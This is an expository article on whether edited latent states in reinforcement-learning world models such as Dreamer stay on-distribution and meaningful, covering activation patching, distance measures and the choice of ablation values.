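# Whether edited world-model latents stay on-distribution and stay meaningful

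## Latent states in world models and what it means to edit one

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an agent's actions. For example, given the recent frames of a video game and a joystick move, it predicts the next frame or a compressed representation of it. Researchers build world models mostly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. With a world model, an agent can practice in thousands of predicted games at once, and a planner can compare many sequences of actions before choosing one.

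Many world models predict with a latent state, an internal vector from which the network computes what comes next. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, sets three conditions for this vector. It must summarise more of the world than the current observation shows, change over time in a way that predicts later states or observations, and reflect the consequences of the agent's actions. A ball's speed illustrates the first condition, since no single frame shows it.

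The latent state lies between what an agent observes and what it does, so it is an obvious place to look for the reasons behind an action. One way to look is to edit the state, which means deliberately changing all or part of it from outside while the network's weights stay fixed. If the agent then acts differently, the changed part seems to have mattered. But an edit can create a vector that the network would never have produced by itself, and the network's behaviour after such an edit may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

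### The recurrent state-space model

The standard example is Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues. The world model in its first three versions is a recurrent state-space model, introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018). It splits the latent state into a deterministic part h and a stochastic part z. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes h as carrying memory and z as capturing uncertainty. Hafner and colleagues combined the two because each has a weakness alone. A network with purely deterministic transitions can predict only one future, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. With purely stochastic transitions, a network has trouble remembering anything for more than a few steps.

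For the third version, DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give equations for each part. With x for the image, a for the action and "~" for "drawn from", the ones that matter for editing are:

- Memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Actor: aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

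At each step, the network first updates its memory from the previous state and action. It can then compute z in two ways. The dynamics predictor uses only the memory to produce the prior state, a forecast made before the new image arrives. The encoder uses both the memory and the new image to produce the posterior state. If an enemy might come through either of two doors, the prior spreads its probability over both, and the posterior concentrates it on the door where the image shows the enemy. Training pushes the prior and posterior towards each other but doesn't require them to match. DreamerV3, for example, does not penalize a gap of up to 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

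To predict beyond the observations, the model uses the prior in place of the posterior and feeds its own output back in at each step. The resulting sequence of latent states is called a rollout, and the Dreamer papers call the process imagination. A rollout typically lasts 15 steps. The actor, the small network that chooses actions, learns from these rollouts and takes h and z directly as input, without an image. The decoder helps train the world model and lets researchers see what a latent state encodes, but the actor doesn't use it, so a convincing decoded image doesn't show that the actor will make a normal decision.

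The form of z affects what an edit can do to it. Early versions used continuous numbers. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) replaced them in DreamerV2 with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. Each variable takes exactly one class, so a sampled z is a string of 1,024 zeros and ones, of which 32 are ones. DreamerV3 keeps the number of variables fixed but increases the number of classes with model size, from 16 to 96. In the version with 32 classes, h is a continuous vector of 4,096 numbers.

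Other world models carry their state forward differently, which changes where an edit can go. DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for World Modeling*) has no recurrent vector. It generates each frame by gradually removing noise from a random image, guided by a short buffer of past frames and actions, and then adds the new frame to the buffer. An edit to its internal activations can therefore affect later steps only by changing the frame it generates. *STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) predicts with a transformer and carries forward both the latest sampled latent and a cache of the transformer's history. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) encodes each frame as an embedding of 192 numbers and predicts the next embedding from a short history of earlier ones. It is trained without reconstructing images, so viewing a latent as an image requires training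 a decoder afterwards. It also has no actor, and instead searches for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the embedding of a goal image.

### One edit, step by step

Suppose a Dreamer agent is playing Pong and the ball is heading for the top of the agent's side of the screen. The agent moves its paddle up. An experimenter wants to know whether it did so because of the encoded height of the ball.

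The experimenter first has to find where the latent state encodes height. A common tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates fitted to predict some known quantity. Probes often succeed. In a task where an agent pushes a block across a table, Maes and colleagues fitted linear probes to LeWorldModel's embeddings, and the predicted location of the block correlated with the true one at 0.986. A successful probe shows that the latent contains the information but not that the model uses it, which editing is supposed to test. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang shifted hidden states along probe directions in DIAMOND and in IRIS, a transformer world model, on the games Breakout and Pong, and the models' predictions changed in correlated ways. Sometimes the latent may contain little to edit. In Video Pinball the ball occupies a single pixel, and Hafner and colleagues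 suspect that DreamerV2 did badly there because reconstructing the image therefore provided too little training signal for a meaningful latent.

Next the experimenter overwrites the part that encodes a high ball with values for a low one. In Dreamer, this means choosing which part of the state to edit, because z encodes new information from the latest frame while h has been tracking the ball over earlier frames. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edited DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. For Dreamer, it changed only the probabilities from which the model draws z and left h unchanged. In Pong, that edit would pair a z for a low ball with an h from a game in which the ball was high.

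The decoder then turns the edited state into a picture, which should show the same game with the ball lower down. Next, the experimenter runs a rollout from the edited state instead of continuing live play, because the next real frame would still show the ball near the top and the encoder would correct z to match. During the rollout, the experimenter can let the actor choose actions, which shows how behaviour changes, or impose a fixed sequence of actions, which isolates the model's predictions. Yao and colleagues imposed a fixed sequence and gave the edited and untouched rollouts the same random noise, so that any difference between them came from the edit.

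Finally, the experimenter compares the actor's choices. If the paddle now goes down, the edit has worked in the most basic sense, but the effect may not last. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, Yao and colleagues replaced an activation in STORM with the one computed from the real frame, and the accuracy of the predicted terrain rose from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, most of the gain was gone, though accuracy was still 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the unedited rollout.

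### From the edit to a conclusion

The experimenter edits the latent state to learn about the unedited agent. They hope to conclude that, in normal play, the agent moves its paddle up because its latent state encodes that the ball is high. This conclusion depends on several premises.

1. The edited and untouched runs differ only in the edit, and the actor chose differently in them.
2. The edited state encodes a low ball and otherwise the same game as before.
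3. The edited state resembles those that the model reaches in ordinary play, so the networks that receive it are working in the range where training shaped them.
4. Those networks turn the edited state into an action by the same computation that they apply to ordinary states.
5. Therefore the encoded height of the ball steers the paddle in ordinary play too.

Matched noise and a controlled starting point are enough to make the two runs comparable. The remaining premises are harder to establish, and they raise three questions: whether the edited state resembles natural ones, whether it means what the editor intended, and whether the model processes it normally. Each question needs its own answer, because a yes to two of them does not guarantee a yes to the third.

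An edited latent state can be natural and still not isolate the variable the experimenter meant to change. For example, the experimenter could copy the complete latent state, h and z together, from another moment of ordinary play in which the ball was low. The copied state is natural because the model produced it. The processing is also normal, since in Dreamer the decoder, the actor and the next prediction depend on nothing in the world model beyond h, z and the chosen action. But at that other moment the ball may also have been moving faster, or the opponent's paddle may have been somewhere else. If the agent's paddle then moves down, the ball's height may not have caused it.

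An edit can fail on likeness and still meet the other criteria. Suppose h contains a direction that has no effect on anything downstream. An edit that correctly lowers the ball but also pushes h a long way in this direction produces a state far from anything in ordinary play, yet the picture, the rollout and the action are the same as they would have been without the push. A test based on distance alone would reject this edit, even though the experiment is informative.

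Abnormal processing is the subtlest failure. An edited state that exactly matched a natural one would be processed normally, because the same numbers would pass through the same weights. But tests of likeness show only that a state is close to natural ones, which may not be enough. For example, the actor might have a unit that switches on above a threshold that natural states approach but never cross. An edit that lands just above the threshold would pass most distance tests and decode to a low ball, but the paddle might move only because this unit drives it through one large weight. Such a unit belongs to a hidden pathway, which is computation that is inactive on natural inputs but that an edit can switch on.

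### Natural states and the choice of reference

Natural states are the latent states that the model reaches on ordinary inputs, without any edit. A state is on-distribution if it lies where natural states are common, both in each coordinate and in their combination. The condition on combinations is harder to meet. In DreamerV2, 32 variables of 32 classes allow about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ different values of z. In its Atari experiments, the agent received 50 million inputs from each game and trained its actor on 468 billion imagined states. Even if every one of those states had a different z, they would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible values. An editor can therefore choose a familiar class for every variable and still produce a combination that the model has never formed.

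"Common" is also stricter than "possible". DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the probabilities for z, so with 32 classes, each class has a probability of at least about 0.03%. Every pattern is therefore possible in principle, and any edited z would pass a test that only checked whether the model could have produced it.

For continuous vectors, researchers often call the region of latent space that natural states occupy the data manifold. This region is curved, and it is thin because environments usually vary in far fewer ways than the vector has coordinates. For example, four numbers describe a pole balanced on a cart: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. If h encoded only those, its natural values would form a four-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space, and edits in nearly every direction would move h off that surface. This is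 a simplification, because real memories hold more than the current physical state, and the term "manifold" applies only figuratively to a z made of zeros and ones.

Training can encourage the natural states to form a simpler shape. LeWorldModel's training objective pushes its embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution that is equally wide in all directions. The model did comparatively poorly in its simplest environment, in which an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest this may be because data with so few degrees of freedom cannot easily fill such a high-dimensional Gaussian. If they are right, parts of the Gaussian correspond to no situation in that environment, so a point can lie inside it and still be off-distribution.

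Whether a state counts as on-distribution depends on the reference set, the collection of natural states chosen for comparison. This set could be the training data or, more narrowly, the states that one policy visits. The two can differ because Dreamer trains on a growing store of experience that includes its early, unskilled play, so a state can be common in training but almost absent from the finished agent's play. The reference set also depends on the task. Hafner and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV2 agent for each Atari game, so the Pong agent's natural states can't serve as the reference set for the Breakout agent.

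Even within one policy on one task, prior and posterior states make different reference sets, because a state the model predicts (prior) need not match the same state after an observation corrects it (posterior). Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Biased Dreams*. Their prior rollouts run on predictions alone, while their posterior-informed rollouts predict one step at a time from a state that an observation has just corrected. To study how learned dynamics pull unusual states back towards familiar ones, they collected both kinds of rollout under a trained policy and trained five additional networks to predict the next latent. They counted states where the networks' predictions agreed most as in-distribution and states where the predictions disagreed most as out-of-distribution. None of the runs included an edit, so even their out-of-distribution states are ones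 the model reaches by itself, and an edit can produce states well outside that range.

The CoinRun tests of Yao and colleagues use yet another population of states. A script played levels that the models had not seen in training, choosing at random between left, right, a jump to the right and no action, and holding each choice for eight steps. This script would rarely bring the character to the coin at the far end of a level, where an agent that plays the game well would routinely end up.

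## How an edit produces a state the model never reaches on its own

Ordinary latent states come out of the encoder or the learned dynamics, so they share whatever regularities those networks produce. An edit bypasses both networks and can break these regularities in several ways. The crudest way is to give a coordinate a value outside its natural range. For example, a sampled z in DreamerV2 contains only zeros and ones, and adding a probe direction to it would produce values like 0.3 and −0.2. Multiplying a continuous activation by a large number can also push it out of range. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experiments on language models multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. An experimenter can catch such edits by recording each coordinate's smallest and largest natural values and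 checking that the edited state stays between them.

This check can miss an edit that goes too far in a valid direction. Suppose the natural states form a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the current state is (1, 0). The circle is vertical at that point, so straight up is a valid direction for small edits. A step of 0.1 ends at (1, 0.1), only 0.005 outside the circle. A step of 1 ends at (1, 1), 0.41 outside the circle, although both coordinates are still within their natural range.

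Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, studied a small recurrent world model that predicts the motion of two colliding objects from a latent state of 192 numbers. They edited the state to change an object's velocity, then used the model's response to tiny changes at the unedited state to predict the full edit's effect on the next eight steps. In two of three separately trained copies of the model, the median error was more than 10% of the effect. This shows that a full-sized edit can act differently from a small one in the same direction, though it doesn't show that the edited states were unnatural. Language models have a similar problem. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching results contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

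### Ordinary values in an unnatural combination

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run, the recipient, with the activation from another run, the donor. When experimenters patch only some of the coordinates, they combine parts of two natural states. The model may never produce that combination on its own, even though the donor's values come from an ordinary input.

Grant and colleagues first prove, for a disc, that an edit can produce a state outside the natural ones. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, and an experimenter makes a patched state by taking the first coordinate from one natural state and the second from another. If the two states are (r, 0) and (0, r), the patched state is (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, which is 41% further than the edge of the disc. This pair is the worst case, but even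 for two states picked uniformly at random from the disc, the patched state falls outside it about 9% of the time.

The general result covers any number of coordinates. Grant and colleagues call a set of states patch-closed if patching any coordinates from one member into another always gives a member. They prove that such a set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take. We can build any of these combinations by starting from a member with the desired first value, patching in the second value from a member that has it, and continuing through the remaining coordinates. Because the set is patch-closed, each patch gives another member, including the final combination.

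Among convex sets (those that contain the line segment between any two of their points), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, so balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes do not. Some non-convex sets also meet it, such as the four corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes.

Latent states are unlikely to form such a box. In the earlier example of a pole on a cart, four numbers describe the situation and h has 4,096 coordinates, so the natural values of h could fill a box only if four coordinates varied and the other 4,092 stayed constant. However, the theorem only guarantees that some pair of states gives an unnatural result. How often this happens, and how far the result lies from natural states, depends on how the coordinates vary together.

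Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The recipient is at (1.5, 1.5) and the donor at (−1.5, −1.5). Patching in the donor's second coordinate gives (1.5, −1.5). If the coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution, about 13% of each coordinate's natural values lie at least 1.5 from the mean, so neither value is unusual by itself, but the two almost never occur together.

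The Mahalanobis distance captures this by scaling the distance from the mean by the natural spread in each direction:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the natural states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. For two standardised coordinates with correlation ρ, the formula becomes D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

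- Recipient (1.5, 1.5): D² = (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 ≈ 2.4, so D ≈ 1.5.
- Patched state (1.5, −1.5): D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45, so D ≈ 6.7.

The recipient and the patched state are both 2.1 from the mean in Euclidean distance. But natural states have a standard deviation of 1.38 along the diagonal where the recipient lies, and only 0.32 in the perpendicular direction, where the patched state lies. If natural states followed a Gaussian with this correlation, about 31% of them would have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as the recipient's, and fewer than two in ten billion would have one at least as large as the patched state's.

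A threshold for this distance must depend on the number of coordinates. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score the answers of language models), flags patched activations with a distance above 2 by default. In a two-dimensional Gaussian, about 14% of natural states exceed that value. In 192 dimensions, nearly all of them do, because the typical distance is about 14. Setting the threshold from the distances of natural states is therefore safer. The measure also assumes that natural states form a single ellipsoidal cloud. If they form a ring, its empty centre has a distance of zero.

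The coordinates that encode a single concept can also be strongly correlated with each other. Jin, Tao and Zhai (2026) argue this about image autoencoders in *FlexCausal*, and add that setting latents to arbitrary values often produces unrealistic images. If the same holds in a world model, changing only some of the coordinates that encode a ball's height may produce a state that encodes no particular height.

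### A new z joined to an old h

In Dreamer's latent state, such a mismatch can occur between h and z. A z from a donor run depends on both the donor's h and its image. If the experimenter puts this z into a recipient and leaves the recipient's h unchanged, each part is natural but the pair may not be. The earlier Pong edit could happen in ordinary play only if the ball crossed most of the screen between two frames.

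The mismatch reaches the actor and the next recurrent state, h. In the four Dreamer-style agents that *ARB4WM* (2026) tests for robustness to attacks, it also reaches the critic, the network that estimates future reward.

The next h is hard to predict and might encode a low ball, a high ball, or a ball moving at an impossible speed. The edit also resembles a normal event in Pong, where the ball disappears after a point and reappears somewhere else for the next serve. If the model processes the edited state as a new serve, the paddle's movement may show how the agent responds to serves but little about why the paddle moved up a moment earlier.

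It is not yet known how unusual these pairs are in trained agents, but the dynamics predictor could be used to measure it. An experimenter could compare the probability it assigns to the donor's z given the recipient's h with the probabilities it assigns to z in ordinary play. Some low probabilities are normal, because real frames contain surprises. But in a DreamerV3 model with 32 classes per variable, if an edit set ten variables to classes at the minimum probability of about 0.03%, those ten choices would have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁵.

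Replacing h as well removes the mismatch but also copies everything else that h encodes about the donor's game. STORM and LeWorldModel have the same problem as Dreamer because they predict from a history of earlier latents, and if only the newest latent is edited, it may not fit that history.

### Measurements on language models

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move the activations of language models from the Llama family.

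- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. The experiment replicated work by Feng and Steinhardt on how a model links entities to their attributes. It used 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared the edited activations with natural ones from contexts where the links really were swapped.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features and then reconstructs it. The experiment compared 2,000 reconstructions at layer 25 of the same model with natural activations.
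- Distributed alignment search learns a rotation that gives a chosen variable its own coordinates, patches those coordinates from a donor, and rotates the result back. The experiment compared 1,000 edited activations from a model with 7 billion parameters with natural activations that had the intended values.

Grant and colleagues' main metric was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud of points into another. They calculated it between the edited and natural activations, using all dimensions. As a baseline, they calculated it between natural activations and the other natural activations that the edits should have reproduced. The baseline is essential because activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 coordinates, and two samples of 2,000 points in that many dimensions lie well apart even if they come from the same distribution.

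All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than the baseline was. The edits often still produced the intended behaviour, so a correct output doesn't show that an activation is natural. The sparse autoencoder activations were further away even though they contained no deliberate change, so an experimenter who edits a feature and then reconstructs the activation starts with an error that the edit didn't cause.

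The appendix adds seven other metrics. Four use either the distance to the nearest natural activation or the one-to-one pairing of edited and natural activations with the smallest total distance. The fifth fits a flat surface to a natural activation's neighbours, using the directions that explain at least 95% of their variance, and measures the edited activation's distance from it. The last two measure how well a mixture of nearby natural activations reproduces the edited one, and how dense the natural activations are around it.

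Using several metrics helps because any one of them can conflict with other evidence. For mean-difference patching, layer 10 had the smallest earth mover's distance of any layer, but Grant and colleagues note that this measure did not always match how separate the two clouds looked in a plot. They present the measurements only as evidence that divergence occurs. Divergence need not invalidate a method's conclusions, since some departures have no effect on later computation. None of the three experiments involved a world model, where an edited state also affects the states that follow it.

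### When the training data set the limit

Sometimes no donor has the combination the experimenter wants. If two things always occur together in the training data, no natural state separates them. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far end of every level, next to the wall. An experimenter who wants to know whether the agent heads for the coin or the wall needs a state with the coin somewhere else, and ordinary play never provides one.

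The missing combination can also involve the past. Suppose a block moves only when a robot arm pushes it. A single frame may show the block in a new place with the arm far away, because the arm could have pushed the block and then withdrawn. But no natural h encodes a block that has just moved by itself. If an edit shifts the block and leaves the arm's recorded movements unchanged, the edited h encodes an event that never happened in training.

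One view is that such an edit is meaningless. Training never corrected the network's output for the edited state, so that output may be arbitrary. The model also may not have separate representations of things that never vary separately. If the block moves whenever the arm pushes and only then, a single coordinate can encode both the push and the motion, and no change to that coordinate can represent one without the other.

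The opposing view is that the edit is a fair test because it describes a possible world, even if the model has never seen it. A level designer can move the coin, a person can slide the block by hand, and a simulator can compute the correct prediction in both cases. These edits can also be the most informative. As long as the coin and the wall appear together, ordinary play can't show which of them attracts the agent, so an experimenter who allows only natural states can't find out.

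Some evidence suggests that a world model can be used to answer such questions. In an earlier paper on the two-object environment, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) abruptly changed both components of an object's velocity without a collision. They altered the observation and passed it through the model's ordinary encoder. The resulting latent state is called a native counterfactual. Models trained only on unaltered trajectories then predicted the next 12 steps well enough to pass in 88.1% of cases, with a median error of 0.179 at the end of the rollout. Models trained on such changes passed in 96.1% of cases, with a median error of 0.050.

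The first group therefore generalised to an event missing from its training data, though with more than three times the error. The test was fairly mild, because Liu and Chen limited the size of the changes, and collisions had already given the models examples of sudden changes in velocity. It also altered the observations, whereas an experimenter who overwrites the latent state directly may create one that the encoder would never form for the same scene.

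Which view is right depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. To predict what the agent would do if someone moved the coin, the experimenter needs an edited state that matches the one the encoder would form in the altered level, and it doesn't matter that training never included that level. The same edit is weaker evidence about ordinary levels, because an agent that heads for a coin in the middle of a level might still follow the wall whenever the coin and wall are together.

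## Choosing a replacement value for the edited part

Every edit needs a new value for the part it overwrites. Sometimes the experimental question determines that value. For example, to test whether an agent would follow a lower ball, the experimenter inserts the encoding of a lower ball. But often the experimenter wants to know whether a part of the latent state matters at all, and so tries to remove the information it carries, which is called ablation. A network can't run with part of its latent state missing, so even an ablation has to insert a value, and that value can change the network's behaviour in ways that removing the information alone would not.

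Researchers developed the main options on language and vision models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for zero, noise, mean and resample ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces optimal ablation and describes matched donors under the name counterfactual ablation. In the table, v(u) is the value of the edited part when the model runs on input u, and ṽ is the replacement value. For a world model, u covers all the frames and actions up to the edit.

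| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | ṽ = 0 | What happens if this part is silent? |
| Noise ablation | ṽ = v(u + ε), with ε ~ N(0, σ²) | What happens if this part is computed from a corrupted input? |
| Mean ablation | ṽ = E[v(u′)], averaged over the inputs u′ in a dataset | What happens if this part stays at its average? |
| Resample ablation | ṽ = v(u′), with u′ drawn at random from a dataset | How much does it matter, on average, if this part comes from an unrelated input? |
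| Matched donor | ṽ = v(π(u)), where π(u) is a copy of u with one property changed | What does this part's encoding of that property do? |
| Optimal ablation | ṽ = the constant c that minimises E[L(M(u, c), M(u))] | How well could the model do without information from this part? |

In the last row, M(u) is the model's normal output, M(u, c) is its output with the part set to c, and L is a loss that measures the difference between them.

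Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all insert a value that doesn't depend on the current input, so none of the part's original information survives. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Noise and matched donors preserve some of that information. When a donor shares most of the recipient's situation, the replacement value keeps most of what the part encoded. This makes it harder to measure the part's overall importance but helps isolate one property.

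A replacement can do damage by removing the original information, which Li and Janson call deletion, and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one. If the false information conflicts with the rest of the activations, the model may respond in a way it never did in training. An experimenter who wants to know how much a part matters is trying to measure the damage from deletion alone, but the measured damage includes both.

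### Average activations and average effects

Mean and resample ablation both use a dataset of ordinary inputs, so they can look like two versions of the same method. McGrath and colleagues stress that they are quite different. Mean ablation inserts the average activation. Resample ablation inserts many real activations, one at a time, and averages their effects. If f(v) is the model's output with the edited part set to v, the two methods calculate:

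- Mean ablation: f(E[v])
- Resample ablation: E[f(v)]

These are equal if f is linear, but a neural network generally isn't.

Replacing a categorical variable with its mean can produce a value the model never samples. Each of the 32 variables in a DreamerV2 latent is a vector of 32 entries, with a one in the position of its class and zeros elsewhere. If a variable takes class 3 in half of the natural states and class 17 in the rest, its mean has 0.5 in both positions, which matches no class. Zero ablation has the same problem, since a vector of 32 zeros also encodes no class.

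Now suppose the two classes encode a ball heading for the top and for the bottom of the screen. The actor has two units that read the corresponding entries, e₃ and e₁₇, and their sum makes it more likely to move the paddle instead of leaving it still:

- A = max(0, 4e₃ − 4e₁₇)
- B = max(0, 4e₁₇ − 4e₃)

With class 3, A is 4 and B is 0. With class 17, A is 0 and B is 4. The sum is 4 either way, so resampling leaves it unchanged, which correctly shows that the sum doesn't depend on the ball's direction. With the mean, both units are 0, so the sum drops to 0. Mean ablation therefore suggests that the actor needs the ball's direction to decide whether to move, but the drop comes entirely from a value that the actor never receives.

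Resampling gives noisy results. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, replacing each layer's activations with those from 15 other prompts. On average, this reduced the layer's direct contribution to the predicted word to about zero, but the result varied substantially between those prompts, so a single resampled value is weak evidence.

Continuous activations can also have two peaks. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) shows a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose values cluster around two peaks, neither at zero. The paper proposes peak ablation, which replaces the neuron's value with its most common one. For a categorical variable, the most common value is always a real class, though the most common classes of all 32 variables may not occur together. The mean of a continuous vector can be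 atypical even when natural states are densest around it, as the section on distance and density explains.

### Replacing part or all of a Dreamer latent

To resample a categorical variable, an experimenter has to take all 32 entries from the same donor. If a variable is class 3 half the time and class 17 the other half, taking those two entries from separate donors would give it both classes a quarter of the time and neither class another quarter.

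Another option is to average the probabilities from which the model draws z. Yao and colleagues made their Dreamer edits to these probabilities. If the average is half class 3 and half class 17, a draw from it always gives a real class. For one variable, this is the same as resampling. For all 32 it isn't, because separate draws ignore the correlations between variables. Suppose natural states came in only two patterns, one with every variable in class 3 and one with every variable in class 17. Then 32 separate draws would reproduce either pattern only about once in two billion attempts.

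Noise can similarly be added to the image or directly to z. Noise added to the image passes through the encoder, so every variable still gets a real class, though perhaps an unusual one for the situation. Adding noise directly to z gives the variables fractional values instead of real classes.

A resampled class is valid for its own variable, but it may conflict with h, as in the earlier Pong edit, or with the other 31 variables. Resampling does nothing to prevent this conflicting kind of spoofing.

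Resampling also dilutes the measured effect of a change, because some random donors have the same value as the recipient. Suppose the agent moves its paddle up 90% of the time when the variable is class 3 and 10% of the time when it is class 17. If the recipient has class 3, and half of the donors have class 3 and half class 17, the average over donors is 50%, a fall of 40 percentage points. A matched donor with class 17 gives a fall of 80 points. Both figures are valid, the first as the average effect of an unrelated value and the second as the effect of reversing the ball's encoded direction.

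Replacing h and z together removes the clash between them but replaces the whole latent state. With the same actions and random draws, the recipient's rollout would become the donor's rollout. The experiment would show that two moments of play lead to different futures, but not which part of the latent state causes the difference.

There are compromises between replacing one variable and replacing the whole state. An experimenter can take all 32 variables from one donor, so they fit each other, though z may still not match h. They can also draw z from the dynamics predictor, which uses the recipient's own h. The new z then fits h as well as the model's forecasts do, and the edit removes only the information that the latest image added. Or they can look for a donor that matches the recipient in everything except the chosen variable. If ordinary play contains no such donor, they can sometimes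 make one by encoding an altered image. This is the native counterfactual that the next section discusses.

### Which replacement does the least damage

Resample ablation comes from causal scrubbing, a method Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 for testing explanations of how a network works. Such an explanation implies that some inputs are interchangeable for a given component. For example, if a unit encodes only the ball's height, its activation from any frame with the ball at that height should work equally well. The experimenter swaps in such activations and checks whether the network still performs as before.

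McGrath and colleagues consider resampling probably the most principled choice, because the network really produced every inserted value. Those values are therefore more likely to keep the usual properties of activations, such as a few extremely large entries. The experimenter can also choose the dataset so that donors share a property that would otherwise confuse the result. Zero, by contrast, is typically out of distribution unless training randomly switched layers off. This is a good argument that the inserted part is on-distribution, but it doesn't show that the combination of that part with everything around it is too.

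Experiments haven't shown that any one replacement value is always the least harmful. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing numbers of feature maps in convolutional networks that classify small images. Fixing the maps at zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their mean. The likely reason is that the units output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers often receive zeros, whereas the mean of a unit that usually outputs zero may be a value it rarely takes. Morcos and colleagues warn that clamping a unit to a very unlikely value would probably damage performance drastically.

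Pochinkov and colleagues got mixed results in four transformers. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next word fragment fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. In a vision transformer, the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons ablated, accuracy was 11.2% with zero ablation and 6.4% with peak ablation.

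Resampling usually did the most damage in this study, and in Mistral it left accuracy between 17.9% and 27.0%. But the donor activations came from random characters, random word fragments or machine-generated text. The result is a reason to be cautious about unnatural donors, but it is little evidence about resampling from ordinary inputs.

Li and Janson did use ordinary inputs, and resampling still did more damage than using the mean. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Anna handed the keys to", which should continue with "Tom". They ablated each attention head and each feed-forward block separately and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For the median component, the table gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from each of the other methods. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components agreed with the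 ranking from matched donors, which were the same sentences with different names.

| Method | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched donors |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched donor | 88.9% | 1 |

Optimal ablation can't produce a higher loss than any other total ablation. Resampling, for example, inserts a series of fixed values, and their average loss can't be lower than the loss from the best single value. All total ablations delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond the optimum to spoofing. On that basis, spoofing caused at least 67% of the median component's loss under mean ablation, 82% under resampling and 89% under zero ablation.

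These numbers weaken the case for using resampling to measure importance. A resampled activation is natural but not neutral, because one taken from a sentence about two other people carries specific, false information that may affect the model's output. Mean ablation may avoid this problem, since an average over many sentences can be too vague to have much effect, but it risks inserting a value unlike any the model produces on real inputs.

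Optimal ablation doesn't ensure that its replacement constant stays close to natural activations. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the loss stops falling, which could in principle produce a strange value that happens to give the right output. For one categorical variable, a simple safeguard is to try all 32 classes and keep the one with the lowest loss. That loss may be a little higher than with unrestricted fractions, but the variable stays valid.

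### When the choice changes the conclusion

Replacement methods differ in more than the size of the damage they cause. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that they don't always agree on which parts matter. The paper studied circuits, which are small sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. To test a circuit, an experimenter ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

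Kevin Wang and colleagues tested a circuit in GPT-2 for naming the right person by replacing activations outside the circuit with their mean. The circuit retained 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. When Miller and colleagues used resampled activations instead of the mean, scores were systematically lower, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components rather than individual connections. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean, and it exceeded 100% with some other combinations of settings.

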